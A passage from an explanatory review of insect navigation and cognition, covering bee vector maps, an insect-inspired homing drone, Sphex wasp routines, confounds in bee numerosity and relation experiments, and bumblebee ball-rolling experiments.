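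Many bees visited one site and then flew directly across to the other. Whether they did so depended on the distances. When both sites were 650 m from the hive and 30° apart, the bees flew the roughly 340 m across, which was much shorter than the flight home. When the sites were 60° apart, the other site was as far away as the hive, and the bees went home instead. With both sites at 300 m, they flew across at either angle. Menzel takes this to mean that the bees knew how the hive and both sites were arranged and chose between destinations. He accepts that path integration could explain these flights considered on their own, but argues that the bee would still have to combine a location learned by flying there with one learned from a dance. To do that, the bee may only need to store both locations in the same form, as vectors from the hive.

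The explanation also assumes that a flying bee, like a walking ant, compares its running total with a remembered vector on the way. This was hard to establish because a bee in the open can also see landmarks. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) used a detour test, which forces a navigator off its intended route and checks whether it still reaches the goal. Here they measured only the bee's first turn to correct its course.

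The researchers trained foragers to a feeder at the end of a tunnel, 12.4 m away. A black and white pattern on the walls increased the visual flow, so the bees registered a flight of several hundred metres. The researchers then caught bees leaving the hive for the feeder and put them into another tunnel, which forced them to fly the first 2 m up to 45° off course. A camera filmed each bee as it came out, for only 0.8 seconds on average, which left little time for landmarks to influence its course.

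Experienced foragers and recruits that had only followed a dance both began to turn back towards the feeder's expected position immediately, and each group's average final bearing pointed at it. But individual bearings varied widely in both groups, and some recruits were more than 90° off.

The average turn could not show whether the bees were aiming for a place or had merely resumed their original compass direction. After a 45° detour, a bee resuming its direction should turn 45° and one heading for the feeder should turn 52°, a difference too small to detect in such scattered data. But many of the bees tested repeatedly were individually fairly consistent, and the few tested on several different detours tended to head for one spot, which suggests that each was aiming for a place. It also suggests that much of the scatter came from differences in where individual bees placed the feeder rather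 than from unsteady flying. Hadjitofi and colleagues say they would need more examples to establish this. Longer or sharper detours would separate the two predictions better, but bees often refused to fly through tunnels 60° or more off course.

### Released in the wrong place

A running total cannot explain how a bee finds its way after an experimenter has carried it somewhere in a dark box. In 2005, Menzel and colleagues reported training honeybees to a feeder and then releasing them elsewhere in the area the bees had explored. The bees first flew the direction and distance that would have been right if nobody had moved them. They then searched in loops, and finally flew straight to a goal. About two thirds went directly to the hive, and the rest flew to the feeder first and then home along their usual route. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* adds that neither the hive nor the feeder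 was visible from where the bees began their straight flights.

By that time the bee had used up its home vector and was in the wrong place, so it must have got its bearings from the landscape. Menzel proposes that it located itself on a map, while Cruse and Wehner propose that its search brought it to a familiar landmark for which it remembered a direction home. Their simulated bee got home this way. Jacobs and Menzel objected that bees were unlikely to remember nothing about landmarks, but Cruse and Wehner's network does have landmark memories. Its real difficulty is explaining the bees that went to the feeder first. Cruse and Wehner had to assume that the outbound and inbound states were both active and alternated, and they could not say why the outbound state should be active at all.

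Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tested the landmark explanation in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. If a landmark reminds a bee to fly north-east, the bee has to use the sun to find north-east. Because the sun moves across the sky, the bee also needs to know the time. The researchers kept bees under anaesthetic for six hours, which delays their internal clock. Bees that relied on the sun would misjudge direction on their first flight and again at every landmark on the way home.

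At a release site with few landmarks, the anaesthetised bees first flew in a direction that differed by an average of 62° from that of untreated bees. Yet 19 of the 24 anaesthetised bees reached the hive, compared with 11 of 13 untreated ones, and their homeward flights were not detectably longer or slower. Cheeseman and colleagues concluded that the bees had steered home using a mental map of the terrain. The sample was small, however. The data are clear evidence against a collapse in homing, but when the researchers compared no effect with a drop of up to 20 percentage points, the evidence was almost evenly balanced.

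Even if the clock-shift had no effect, the bees may have found their way without a map. In a letter, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) pointed out that insects can steer by view memory without a compass. They turn until the scene in front of them best matches one they remember, then go that way. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at the experimental site and compared views from different places. At two release points, the direction that best matched the view from the feeder towards the hive was close to the true direction of the hive.

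They also doubted that the anaesthetic had shifted the bees' compass, because it could have erased the home vector instead. The direction predicted by the clock-shift was also the direction of the feeder. At least 8 of the 24 bees flew that way first, and those bees may have been following familiar views.

Menzel considers these arguments refuted because the skyline in the main experiment rose less than 2° above the horizon, about the limit of what a bee can resolve, and because a bee's clock takes days to recover from such a shift. His skyline argument has some force, since the two release points in the reconstruction came from a second experiment, at a site with a prominent row of bushes. But a flying bee also sees the ground below it, as Cheung and colleagues noted, and the bees in the main experiment could see ground patterns. His point about the clock answers the objection that the bees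 had reset their clocks within minutes. Menzel attributes this objection to Cheung and colleagues, but their letter does not contain it. The reply does not address the possibility that the anaesthetic erased the home vector.

A later experiment is harder to explain without something like a map. Menzel describes how Wang and colleagues, in 2023, caught bees that had followed a dance for a feeder 388 m from the hive and released them at five other places. The bees' first flights differed between release sites, and their later searches tended towards the feeder's real position. Cruse and Wehner's network would have sent them along the danced vector from every site. It is also unclear how matching views could have led them to a feeding place they knew only from a dance. To aim for it, a bee would have to recognise where it was, know how that place lay relative to the hive, and combine this with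 the danced vector. However, a search that tends towards a place is weaker evidence than a straight flight to it, and ground features can also attract searching bees.

### Vectors attached to places

A bee could do this without a unified representation of the landscape if it remembered a home vector for each familiar place. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) calls such a set of memories a vector map. If **a** and **b** are the positions of places A and B relative to the nest, the home vectors stored at the two places are −**a** and −**b**. Subtracting the home vector for B from the one for A gives (−**a**) − (−**b**) = **b** − **a**, which is the route from A to B. The calculation does not use the running total, so it also works for an animal that someone has carried to A.

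Patel and colleagues looked for the necessary memories in bumblebees. They clipped the bees' wings and let them walk between a hive entrance and a central feeder in a plain round arena, under polarised light that served as a compass. After three days they rotated the light by 90°. A bee that used the running total from its current trip would head for the hive, but one that used a vector remembered from training would head at right angles to that direction. At first the bees mostly searched where the old vector led. When that failed, they tried the other direction, and over ten trips came to favour it.

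The bees might have been learning to trust their running total, or they might have stored a new vector. To find out which, the researchers waited until a bee had oriented correctly on two trips in a row, then carried it from the hive entrance to the feeder so that it had no running total to use. The 13 bees in this test still headed mainly along the line to the hive, so they had stored a new vector. They also sometimes searched where the old vector led, which means they had kept both.

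Desert ants, by contrast, do not recall a stored home vector when they are at a familiar feeder, according to Patel and colleagues. Bumblebees therefore have one component of a vector map that ants seem to lack. But both of the bees' memories were of the same feeder, under two different light settings. The experiment did not test whether bees attach different vectors to different places, or whether they can subtract one vector from another to find a shortcut.

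Some evidence suggests that honeybees do link distances to places. Menzel and Galizia (2024), in *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, trained bees to a feeder at the end of a patterned 6 m tunnel, 321 m from the hive. More waggles in each run of the dance signal a greater distance. The bees' dances averaged 4.3 waggles per run when they could see the surrounding landscape through the roof of the tunnel, and 8.1 when screens hid it. The difference of 3.8 is close to the 4.1 waggles that bees new to the area performed for a tunnel of the same length attached to their hive. The bees apparently ignored the exaggerated distance in the tunnel when they could see where they were.

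### Errors as evidence, and what counts as a map

Shortcuts have not settled the dispute because both sides predict them. An ant that follows its running total and an ant with a complete map would both walk from A to B, so repeating the two-feeder experiment with more ants would not help. Errors can distinguish the rival mechanisms if the mechanisms would produce different ones. The misplaced searches of Voegeli's ants distinguish path integration from scent, because a faulty compass would not mislead an ant that was following a scent. Distinguishing path integration from a map requires making the running total wrong while leaving the place recognisable. In Cruse and Wehner's proposed test, which does this, an ant without a map should miss B by 4.5 m.

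If bees had flown home by sun-based directions, the clock-shift should have sent them astray, but it apparently did not. This counts against sun-based directions but not against view memory, which the clock-shift would not be expected to disrupt.

Whether stored vectors that support new routes amount to a map depends on how freely the animal can combine them. The review *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* reports that most investigators require at least several locations in one coordinate system, from which the animal can work out paths between arbitrary points. A desert ant's food vectors all start at the nest and use the same compass, so they form a coordinate system. But the ant can apparently use them only with a correct running total of its movements, so if someone carries it to a feeder it knows, it cannot work out the route to another. Voegeli and colleagues decline to call this even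 a vector map, because there is no evidence yet that ants attach stored vectors to any place except the nest.

A bee that could recall a home vector at every familiar place, and combine it with the vector to any other familiar place, would meet the minimum requirement and could reasonably be said to have a map, even if it kept each vector in a separate memory. Patel and colleagues present the vector map as an alternative to a centralised cognitive map, but it is close to Menzel's current model, in which a bee's map is a network of remembered aerial views. Each view has its own home vector, and neighbouring views are linked where they overlap.

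The main difference is in those links, and errors could again show which account is right. Suppose an experimenter gave a bee a false idea of where one place was. If the bee stored a separate vector for each place, only its routes to and from that place should go wrong. If it worked out the positions of neighbouring places together, its estimates for the neighbours should shift as well.

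## A drone that homes like a honeybee

Biologists have to infer what a bee remembers from where it flies, which is one reason the dispute over maps has lasted so long, whereas engineers know what they put into a navigating machine. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a method for small drones that combines path integration with view memory. A drone using Bee-Nav flew winding routes of up to 600 m and usually came back to within half a metre of its starting point. It had no map, and its neural network took up at most 42 kilobytes.

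### View memory and the mushroom body

An insect using view memory turns until the scene in front of it matches a stored one, so a view it stored while facing the nest will lead it towards the nest. An insect with many stored views can compare the scene with all of them at once and go in whichever direction looks most familiar, without having to find the right view for its present position.

*Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory in Complex Natural Environments* (Ardin, Peng and colleagues, 2016) proposes that ants do this with the mushroom body, a brain region best known for learning which smells go with rewards. In the paper's computer model, 360 input neurons carry a coarse image to 20,000 Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. Each Kenyon cell receives signals from ten randomly chosen inputs and fires only if several are active together. Each image therefore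 activates only about 200 of these cells, and even similar images activate rather different sets.

All the Kenyon cells connect to a single output neuron. As the ant follows its home vector towards the nest, a reward signal weakens the connections from whichever cells are active. If the ant sees the same view again, the output neuron barely responds, so a weak response means the view is familiar. The model learns a view in one exposure and recognises it without searching through stored images.

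Ardin and colleagues tested the model in a virtual copy of their field site, on 15 routes of about 8 m that real ants had walked through grass and scrub. The simulated ant learned a view every 10 cm and then tried to retrace the route. Whenever it strayed more than 20 cm from it, the researchers counted an error and put the ant back. It averaged 2.6 errors per route, compared with 18.7 for random steering and 1.1 for a program that kept every image and compared them all.

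The evidence that real insects use the mushroom body in this way is mixed. The region grows or reorganises when ants and bees begin to forage, and cockroaches get worse at finding a place by sight when experimenters silence the region. But fruit flies depend on the central complex for a similar task. Ardin and colleagues used a model because these circuits are hard to measure or alter in an ant that is navigating naturally.

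### How Bee-Nav works

Sahabot 2, a ground robot that navigated in the desert in about 2000, already had both path integration and visual homing, but its builders tested them separately. Most later insect-inspired robots used stored views to retrace their outward route, which makes the return long if that route was winding. Honeybees make one or more short learning flights around the hive before they forage, and Bee-Nav starts the same way.

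The drone flies widening loops around its home, out to about 2.5 m in a small arena or 6.3 m outdoors, and takes panoramic pictures at about 36 points. As it flies, it keeps a home vector by path integration. One sensor measures how fast the ground passes below, a laser measures height, and a gyroscope measures turns. The drone does not use a compass.

A small network then learns to convert each picture into a home vector, using path integration for the correct answers. The vector is relative to the direction the drone is facing. Suppose the drone is 4 m east and 3 m north of home. If it faces west, home is 4 m ahead and 3 m to the left. If it faces north, home is 3 m behind and 4 m to the left. Shifting a panoramic picture sideways has the same effect as turning the drone, so the researchers could make 360 training examples from each picture. They usually trained the network on a laptop,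 but the drone's own computer could also do it, finishing a minute after the learning flight.

After training, the drone flies off on its task, updating its home vector as it goes. It then flies straight back to where the vector places its home. By now the vector has accumulated errors, so the drone is probably some distance away. It uses the network to cover the rest of the distance. The drone takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives, and moves forward by 10 cm plus 13% of the estimated distance home, so an estimate of 5 m produces a step of 75 cm. It then repeats the process. This method tolerates quite inaccurate estimates, because a short step brings the drone closer to home as long as its direction is less than 90° off.

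### What the network learns

In the supplement to their paper, Ou and colleagues used a simplified simulation to work out how a network could find home from landmarks. Place home at (0, 0) and a landmark 3 m east and 3 m north of it, at (3, 3). A robot with a compass at (5, 1) sees the landmark 2 m to the west and 2 m to the north, at (−2, 2). Subtracting the landmark's position gives the home vector:

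(−2, 2) − (3, 3) = (−5, −1)

A network with only six connections, trained on examples of this kind, learned weights that perform exactly this subtraction, so it works from positions it has never visited.

A robot without a compass can't find its way home using a single landmark that looks the same from every side, because it can tell how far away the landmark is but not which direction home is in. Two distinguishable landmarks solve the problem because the line between them serves as a compass. The real drone is in this situation.

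In simulated forests, the larger of the drone's two networks always reached home from inside the area of the learning flight, and in some forests it did so from 2.5 times as far out. A program that stored all 147 training pictures with their vectors, and followed the average of the three best matches, did worse. The network had therefore learned something more general than a table of pictures, although it still applied only to one home. Realistic scenes are harder to analyse, and the researchers do not know exactly how the network solves the task in a forest. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, they expect that it recognises individual trees, but they did not trace this in its neurons.

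### How well the drone homes

The researchers counted a flight as a success if the drone ended within 0.5 m of home. The smaller network has 868 adjustable numbers and takes up 3.4 kilobytes, and the larger has 10,820 and takes up 42.3 kilobytes.

| Setting | Network | Outbound distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 m arena, visual homing only | Both | None | 100% (48 flights) |
| Two indoor halls and a tennis court | 3.4 kB | 30–110 m | 100% |
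| Large open field, low wind | 42.3 kB | 200–330 m | 80% |
| Large open field, high wind | 42.3 kB | 200–330 m | 50% |
| Large open field, all flights | 42.3 kB | 200–600 m | 70% |

The percentages for full flights come from very few trials. The researchers made four or five flights in each setting, and a referee counted six successes in nine flights on the open field, or seven in ten including the single 600 m flight. The drone therefore probably succeeded in four of five flights in low wind and two of four in high wind. A plausible reason for the difference is that the drone has to tilt by up to 30° in strong wind, which distorts its pictures. In the failed flights, the drone also began visual homing at the edge of the learned area, far from where it had taken any training picture.

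The drone flew a winding outward path of more than 600 m, then returned about 150 m in a straight line. Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees* describes the drones as homing from up to 600 m away, but the field measured only 400 by 500 m. The drone's path integration recorded the outward path as 500 m. This error largely cancels if the drone misjudges the return by the same proportion, as with the ants that walked both ways on stilts.

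The learned area has to be large enough to catch the drone when it returns with an inaccurate home vector. To estimate the size needed, Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 three-minute outbound flights with errors like those of the real drone. The circle containing 99% of the return flights' end points had 3.84% of the area, and about a fifth of the radius, of the circle containing 99% of the outbound flights' end points. With the accuracy of another flying robot, which has a compass, the area fell to 0.24%. A referee objected that a small percentage follows almost automatically from assuming accurate path integration. The researchers agreed that it follows from the design, and replaced their original headline figure of about 0.5% with a range that depends on accuracy.

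### What it cannot do

Bee-Nav can guide the drone only to and from a single home. A conventional robot map lets a robot plan a route between any two places on it, but takes far more memory, about 600 megabytes in one of the halls where the drone flew. Ou and colleagues describe their drone's abilities as a strict subset of those a conventional map provides.

The drone also depends on recognisable landmarks near its home. On the open field, the researchers had to put objects on the ground, because distant trees indicate direction but hardly look different when the drone moves a few metres. The smaller network failed there even with these objects, often giving directions more than 90° off. Long corridors with many similar places would also cause trouble. Sun glare can act as a false landmark, and if someone removes an important real one, the drone cannot detect that it needs a new learning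 flight.

If visual homing fails, the drone does not begin a systematic search as a desert ant would. It also does not recognise its home on arrival, so the researchers stopped each flight when the drone was close enough. The design implies that the drone would make the same mistake as the displaced ant. If someone carried it 50 m with its motion sensors off, its straight return would end 50 m from home, and the network would then have to interpret scenes very different from those it was trained on.

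Ou and colleagues state that the strategy "does not yet involve any cognitive map according to the common definition". The network outputs directions home from the drone's present position, and the drone learns the surroundings of only one place. The researchers suggest storing the positions of several places relative to home and subtracting one from another to find a new route, the same calculation a bee with a vector map would need. They expect this to be easy to program conventionally but harder to achieve with neural networks alone.

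### What a working copy proves about bees

The drone is good evidence that path integration and a small view memory are enough for a long outward trip and a direct return. Path integration is accurate enough to train the view memory that later corrects it, which was not obvious in advance.

Bee-Nav's mechanism is sufficient for homing, but as with Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect, the animal may not use the same one. Unlike a bee, Bee-Nav has no sky compass, and its training adjusts every connection in the network by a method that brains are not known to use. When Ou and colleagues tested a model closer to the mushroom body, it reached home in a simple simulated scene but often got stuck in a forest. That model learned only whether home was to the left or right, whereas Bee-Nav learned a full vector, so this difference, rather than the circuit, may explain the failure.

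The researchers also looked for signs of the mechanism in radar tracks of honeybees. Imperfect training answers should make the last part of a homing flight more winding, and the bees' flights were more winding near the hive. In 36 flights, the bees also slowed from an average of 5.8 m/s to 4.0 m/s on entering the area of a typical learning flight. However, a bee looking for the hive entrance would also slow down and turn more, and Ou and colleagues accept that the tracks do not establish the mechanism. They propose interfering with a bee's path integration during its learning flights, which should change its later returns if it learns as the drone does.

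Real bees do not always fly home in a nearly straight line, as the drone does. Deccan Chronicle's *Honey Bees Are Expert Navitgators With Stunning Precision* (2026) reports a University of Freiburg study in which each bee kept closely to its own preferred route both out and back. According to Open Magazine's *Honey Bees Follow Personal Flight Routes With Incredible Precision, Study Finds* (2026), the bees relied on visual landmarks. Bee-Nav does not store routes, so it can explain at most part of how bees navigate.

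### Insect designs and transformers

Some researchers want to base robots on insect brains instead of transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024) argues that transformers need too much data, computing power and energy, and become unreliable outside their training data. A honeybee has a tiny brain but can navigate well after about twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive. The paper attributes this to the specialised modules in the insect brain, each of which evolved to suit regularities in the information it handles, such as the pattern of polarised light in the sky. A transformer starts without such modules and has to learn everything from data.

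Marshall is affiliated with Opteran Technologies, which sells navigation systems modelled on insect brains, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The drone provides some independent evidence for it. Its designers divided homing into two parts and gave each a specialised solution that needs little computation, and the result runs on a computer the size of a credit card. Sarah Bergbreiter, an engineer who was not involved, told Scientific American that such low computing needs make serious outdoor use of very small robots plausible.

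The drone does not support the argument for copying insect circuits, though. Its view memory is an ordinary image-processing network trained by standard methods, and the larger version even has an attention mechanism, a simpler relative of the component that defines transformers. The drone takes only the division of labour from bees. Ou and colleagues also did not compare it with a transformer. People hope to use transformers for robots that can do many different jobs, and a drone that does one job with little computation is no evidence about the best design for those robots.

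Marshall and Barron also claim that transformers do not reason, while insects have an elementary world model, meaning information about the layout of their surroundings that they can use to make predictions. Bee-Nav does not support this claim, because it finds its way home without anything resembling the unified representation of space that Marshall and Barron attribute to insects.

*An Efficient Insect-inspired Approach for Visual Point-goal Navigation* (Lu and Webb, 2026) provides a more direct comparison with large-scale training. Lu and Webb built a simulated agent from simplified models of the mushroom body and central complex, and tested it on a benchmark in which a robot must reach given coordinates inside a building. The agent heads straight for the goal, and when it hits something, it learns to steer away from similar views. It performed about as well as leading agents that had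 learned from enormous numbers of simulated trials, using a tiny fraction of the computation. But the simulator gave the agent its exact position throughout, so its position estimate could not drift. The agent could also attempt the same route up to 20 times, and the researchers erased its memory before each new route.

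## Bees and wasps on problems other than navigation

Natural selection has shaped insect navigation for so long that success at it is weak evidence of what else an ant or a bee can do. Problems that insects rarely or never meet in nature are more informative. Researchers have tested bees on number, spatial relations and relative size, and in 2026 a Finnish team gave bumblebees a version of a problem devised for chimpanzees. The bees did well on all of these problems, but it is often unclear how they solved them. Many people had already decided that insects are automata, largely because of a story about a wasp.

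### The wasp and the moved cricket

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her larvae to eat. She drags a cricket to the entrance, goes down alone, then comes back up and pulls it in by its antennae. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described an experiment on this routine in 1879, and his account appeared in English in *The Hunting Wasps* (1916). While a wasp was underground, he moved her cricket a short distance. She came up, dragged it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

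The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the story famous a century later. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent until someone exposes the fixed routine behind it, and contrasted it with people's ability to notice that they are repeating themselves. Dennett used the wasp to ask whether human choices might also be routines, only harder to expose. *Sphexishness and Capability*, a philosophical paper that uses the wasp as its model case, describes her as stuck in a rut that is "glaringly obvious" to people.

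Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to Fabre and followed the experiments on it up to 1985. He found that the retellings had left out the wasps that changed their behaviour. Fabre himself had met some in another colony. After he moved one wasp's cricket two or three times, she took it by the antennae and dragged it straight down into her burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later.

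The wasp that repeated her inspection forty times was probably following a rule to inspect the burrow whenever a cricket arrives at the entrance. Fabre kept triggering the rule by moving the cricket, much as experimenters made ants run away from their own nest by releasing them at its entrance. The rule is sensible in ordinary life, because something may have got into the burrow. In *More Hunting Wasps*, Fabre describes another wasp, *Tachytes*, that blocks her burrow with a small stone and gravel while she is away hunting, which keeps out intruders and loose earth.

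Forty repetitions are good evidence about that wasp in that situation but not about wasps in general, and Fabre's second colony contradicts the general claim. But the wasps that changed their behavior need not have understood what Fabre was doing. Their urge to inspect may have weakened after several inspections in quick succession. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could disturb the burrow as well as the cricket. A wasp whose urge had weakened would still skip the inspection, whereas one that kept track of whether the burrow was safe should start inspecting again.

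### Number tests without number

Bees have a much better reputation for problem solving than wasps. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* lists simple mathematics and the concept of zero among the abilities past studies have attributed to bees. Most of this research uses cards printed with different numbers of shapes. Experimenters put sugar at the cards with more shapes, or at those with fewer, then test whether the bee applies the rule to new cards.

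The difficulty is that other properties of a card change with the number of shapes. Experimenters often keep the total black area constant so that a bee cannot just choose the darker card. But suppose a card has n equal squares with a total area of A. Each square has sides of √(A/n), so the total length of all the edges is:

n × 4√(A/n) = 4√(nA)

One square with an area of 4 cm² has 8 cm of edge, while four equal squares with the same total area have 16 cm. Keeping the total area constant therefore makes edge length a reliable guide to number. More shapes also tend to cover a wider region of the card and to have a higher spatial frequency, meaning more alternation between dark and light.

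MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested whether honeybees rely on non-numerical cues. They used the cards from a prominent 2018 study in which honeybees seemed to rank zero below one. Ten bees learned to choose the cards with more shapes, and ten learned to choose those with fewer. Correct cards offered sugar water and incorrect ones bitter quinine. Each bee trained until it got eight of ten consecutive choices right, which took 41 choices on average. It then took three tests with plain water on every card, so that it could not learn the answers as it went.

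The tests suggest that the bees had mostly learned to use edge length, spread and spatial frequency rather than number. In the first test, the cards showed a kind of shape the bees had not seen in training, and 71% of choices followed the number rule. That result alone could have been taken as evidence that the bees had learned "more" and "fewer". In the second test, every card had two shapes, but some cards scored higher on the other three cues. A bee using number would have had no preference, yet about 67% of choices went to the cards whose cues matched the bee's training. In the third test, the cards with two shapes scored higher on all three cues than the cards with three. About 63% of choices followed the cues, so bees trained to choose more shapes now mostly chose fewer.

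The researchers also built a model with nine simulated neurons. Seven respond to different spatial frequencies, one makes the decision, and one signals reward or punishment. Although nothing in it represents number, the model reproduced the main results of the 2018 study. It applied its rule to new shapes and to numbers outside its training range, and it treated an empty card as less than a card with one shape. An empty card has no edges and no alternation between dark and light, so the model can rank it lowest without any concept of zero.

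These results do not prove that bees cannot count, because the bees may have registered number as well and given it less weight. The three cues changed together, so the tests also cannot show which of them the bees used. MaBouDi and colleagues say that they are not dismissing all research on animal number. The review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* (Gatto, Loukola and Agrillo, 2021) finds the quantity skills of invertebrates substantially similar to those of vertebrates. But it also describes an experiment in which untrained honeybees chose between 13 pairs of quantities of artificial flowers. They preferred the larger quantity only when the smaller one was a single flower.

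A better test has to account for all the cues at once. If an experimenter removes edge length in one test and spatial frequency in another, a bee that has learned both can pass each test by using the cue that remains. MaBouDi and colleagues therefore recommend, at a minimum, varying every such cue in training and then checking them all in a single unrewarded test. Some of them had done this with bumblebees, using ten cards at once, and found no sign that the bees relied on edge length or the other visual cues. Even those bees might have used the time it took to scan all the shapes on a card. Success across different senses is harder to explain by such cues, because a picture and a series of sounds have no edge length or spatial frequency in common. In one experiment, monkeys saw and heard a mixed series of shapes and tones, and then picked the picture with the matching number of squares.

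### A spatial relation and the order of inspection

A second kind of experiment tests whether bees can learn a relation such as "above". Typically, the bee sees two patterns, one over the other. The reference pattern stays the same throughout the experiment, while the other varies. The bee gets sugar when the varying pattern is above the reference and not when it is below. Because one pattern keeps changing, the bee seems to need the relation between the two to choose correctly.

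A bee may not need the abstract rule if it always looks at the patterns in the same order. If a bee that starts at the bottom sees the reference first on every rewarded card and something else first on every unrewarded one, it can solve the problem by learning to land when the first pattern is the reference. In 2018, Guiraud and colleagues used high-speed video to watch how honeybees inspected the patterns in a test of this kind. They found that stereotyped flight movements and inspecting the patterns one after another could let bees solve the relational problem as a simple discrimination. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020) cite this result in *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* and add that some individual bees may nonetheless have followed the abstract rule.

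Video revealed this strategy by showing where the bees looked before they chose. The scores alone would not have revealed it, because a bee that understood "above" and a bee that started at the bottom would both choose correctly. A control test could distinguish the two strategies by showing the patterns one at a time in varying order, or by making the bee enter at the top. A bee that had learned only what to expect at the bottom should then fail.

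Researchers have raised similar doubts about tests of "same" and "different", in which a bee sees one pattern and later has to choose its match. A computer model by Cope and colleagues reproduces the bees' behaviour without representing sameness or difference.

### A rule learned and then set aside

Sometimes a simpler strategy hides an ability the animal has. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka trained 18 bumblebees to choose by relative size. On each visit, a bee found six discs on a wall, three with a larger shape and three with a smaller one. Ten bees got sugar for choosing the larger shape and eight for choosing the smaller.

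The researchers changed the shapes, colours and positions between visits to rule out simpler cues. The shapes came in three sizes, with only two used on each visit, so a medium shape could be right on one visit and wrong on the next. A medium rectangle also had a larger area than a large cross, so a bee could not succeed by remembering an absolute size.

The bees' overall accuracy rose to 70% over 30 visits, but their first and second choices on each visit do not suggest that they were steadily getting better at the rule.

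| Choice | After the first 20 visits | Last 10 visits |
|---|---|---|
| First choice on a visit | Up to 72% correct | 54%, not distinguishable from chance |
| Second choice on a visit | About chance | 73% correct |

A bee applying a size rule should get its first choice right, because it can compare the shapes before landing. In the last ten visits, the bees apparently guessed first. If they found sugar, they chose the same size again, and if they found quinine, they switched to the other size. Psychologists call this strategy win-stay, lose-switch.

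The researchers checked this by looking at what each bee chose after a right or wrong first choice. After a right choice, two of the five remaining discs are correct, so a bee choosing at random would succeed 40% of the time. After a wrong choice, three of the five are correct, so it would succeed 60% of the time. Late in training, the bees did better than chance in both cases. They tended to choose discs farther away, so they were not simply moving on to the next disc.

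MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that the bees switched because the new strategy was more efficient, and a rough calculation supports this. A bee that followed win-stay, lose-switch perfectly would make at most one mistake per visit, and half a mistake on average. A bee that used the size rule with 72% accuracy on every choice would average more than one mistake before finding all three rewards. The bees followed the new strategy imperfectly, but it was reasonable to adopt, and they didn't have to compare sizes before the first landing.

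The bees had not forgotten the relative-size rule. In later tests every disc held plain water, so a bee could not use the taste of sugar or quinine to learn whether its first choice had been right, and the bees again chose by relative size. Someone who looked only at first choices late in training would have concluded that the bees had never learned the rule. That would have mistaken a different strategy for a missing ability, a kind of error that Morgan's canon, with its preference for the simpler explanation, does not prevent.

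### A ball under an out-of-reach flower

In the 1910s, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach and left boxes nearby. The chimpanzee stacked the boxes and climbed them, which Köhler regarded as insight. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published a version of this experiment with bumblebees in *Science*.

Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* describes an earlier experiment in which untrained bumblebees watched a trained one roll a ball to the centre of an arena. The trained bee always moved the farthest ball, because the researchers had fixed the nearer ones in place during its training. On their own turn, the observers moved the nearest ball, so they were not simply copying the trained bee. The bees in the 2026 experiment had no demonstrator to watch.

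The test chamber was about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high, too low for a bee to fly in and too high for it to reach the ceiling from the floor. An artificial blue flower hung from the ceiling above one of four pits in the floor, each shaped to hold a small foam ball. A bee could reach the flower by rolling the ball into the pit below it and climbing onto the ball. Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes.

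The bees that solved the ceiling problem had earlier experience with the flower and the ball, which Prisco describes in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, a CNN report. They first found sugar in a blue flower on the floor, with a ball nearby. The ball then covered the flower, and the bees pushed it off to get the sugar. About 75% of the bees with both kinds of experience solved the ceiling problem. Bees in two control groups, one that knew the flower but not the ball and another that knew neither, did not solve it.

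Bumblebees roll balls without a reward, apparently in play, so some might have put the ball in the right place by accident. Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) quotes Loukola raising this possibility. A bee might also have steered by sight, pushing the ball towards the blue flower because blue attracted it. The researchers ran further experiments to test these explanations. The study's data page, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), describes these experiments.

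| Test | What it was meant to rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier hides the flower from where the ball starts | Steering towards a visible flower | 16 of 22 bees succeeded |
| Several barriers, with a control group that has no flower | Rolling the ball through the openings in play | Bees with a flower succeeded, at a rate of about 80% in one press report of the barrier tests |
| Two hidden compartments, with the flower's location shown beforehand | Guessing, and steering by sight | 23 of 30 bees chose the correct side |

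Smithsonian magazine and Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* both give a count of 16 of 22 for the single barrier. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* gives the same figure as the overall result. Refractor also describes the test with two compartments, in which the trial ended as soon as the ball entered either one. In that test, 23 of 30 bees were correct, and guessing would produce at least that many correct choices only about 0.3% of the time. Sixteen of the 23 went straight to the correct side, and the other seven first moved towards the wrong one.

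Bhambore told Scientific American that a few bees hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower without using the ball. This method was arguably better than the intended one, since it needed no ball. The researchers did not mention these bees in the paper and counted them as failures, so the success rate measures how many bees used the ball, which is not quite the same as how many found a way to the flower.

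### Insight or two learned responses

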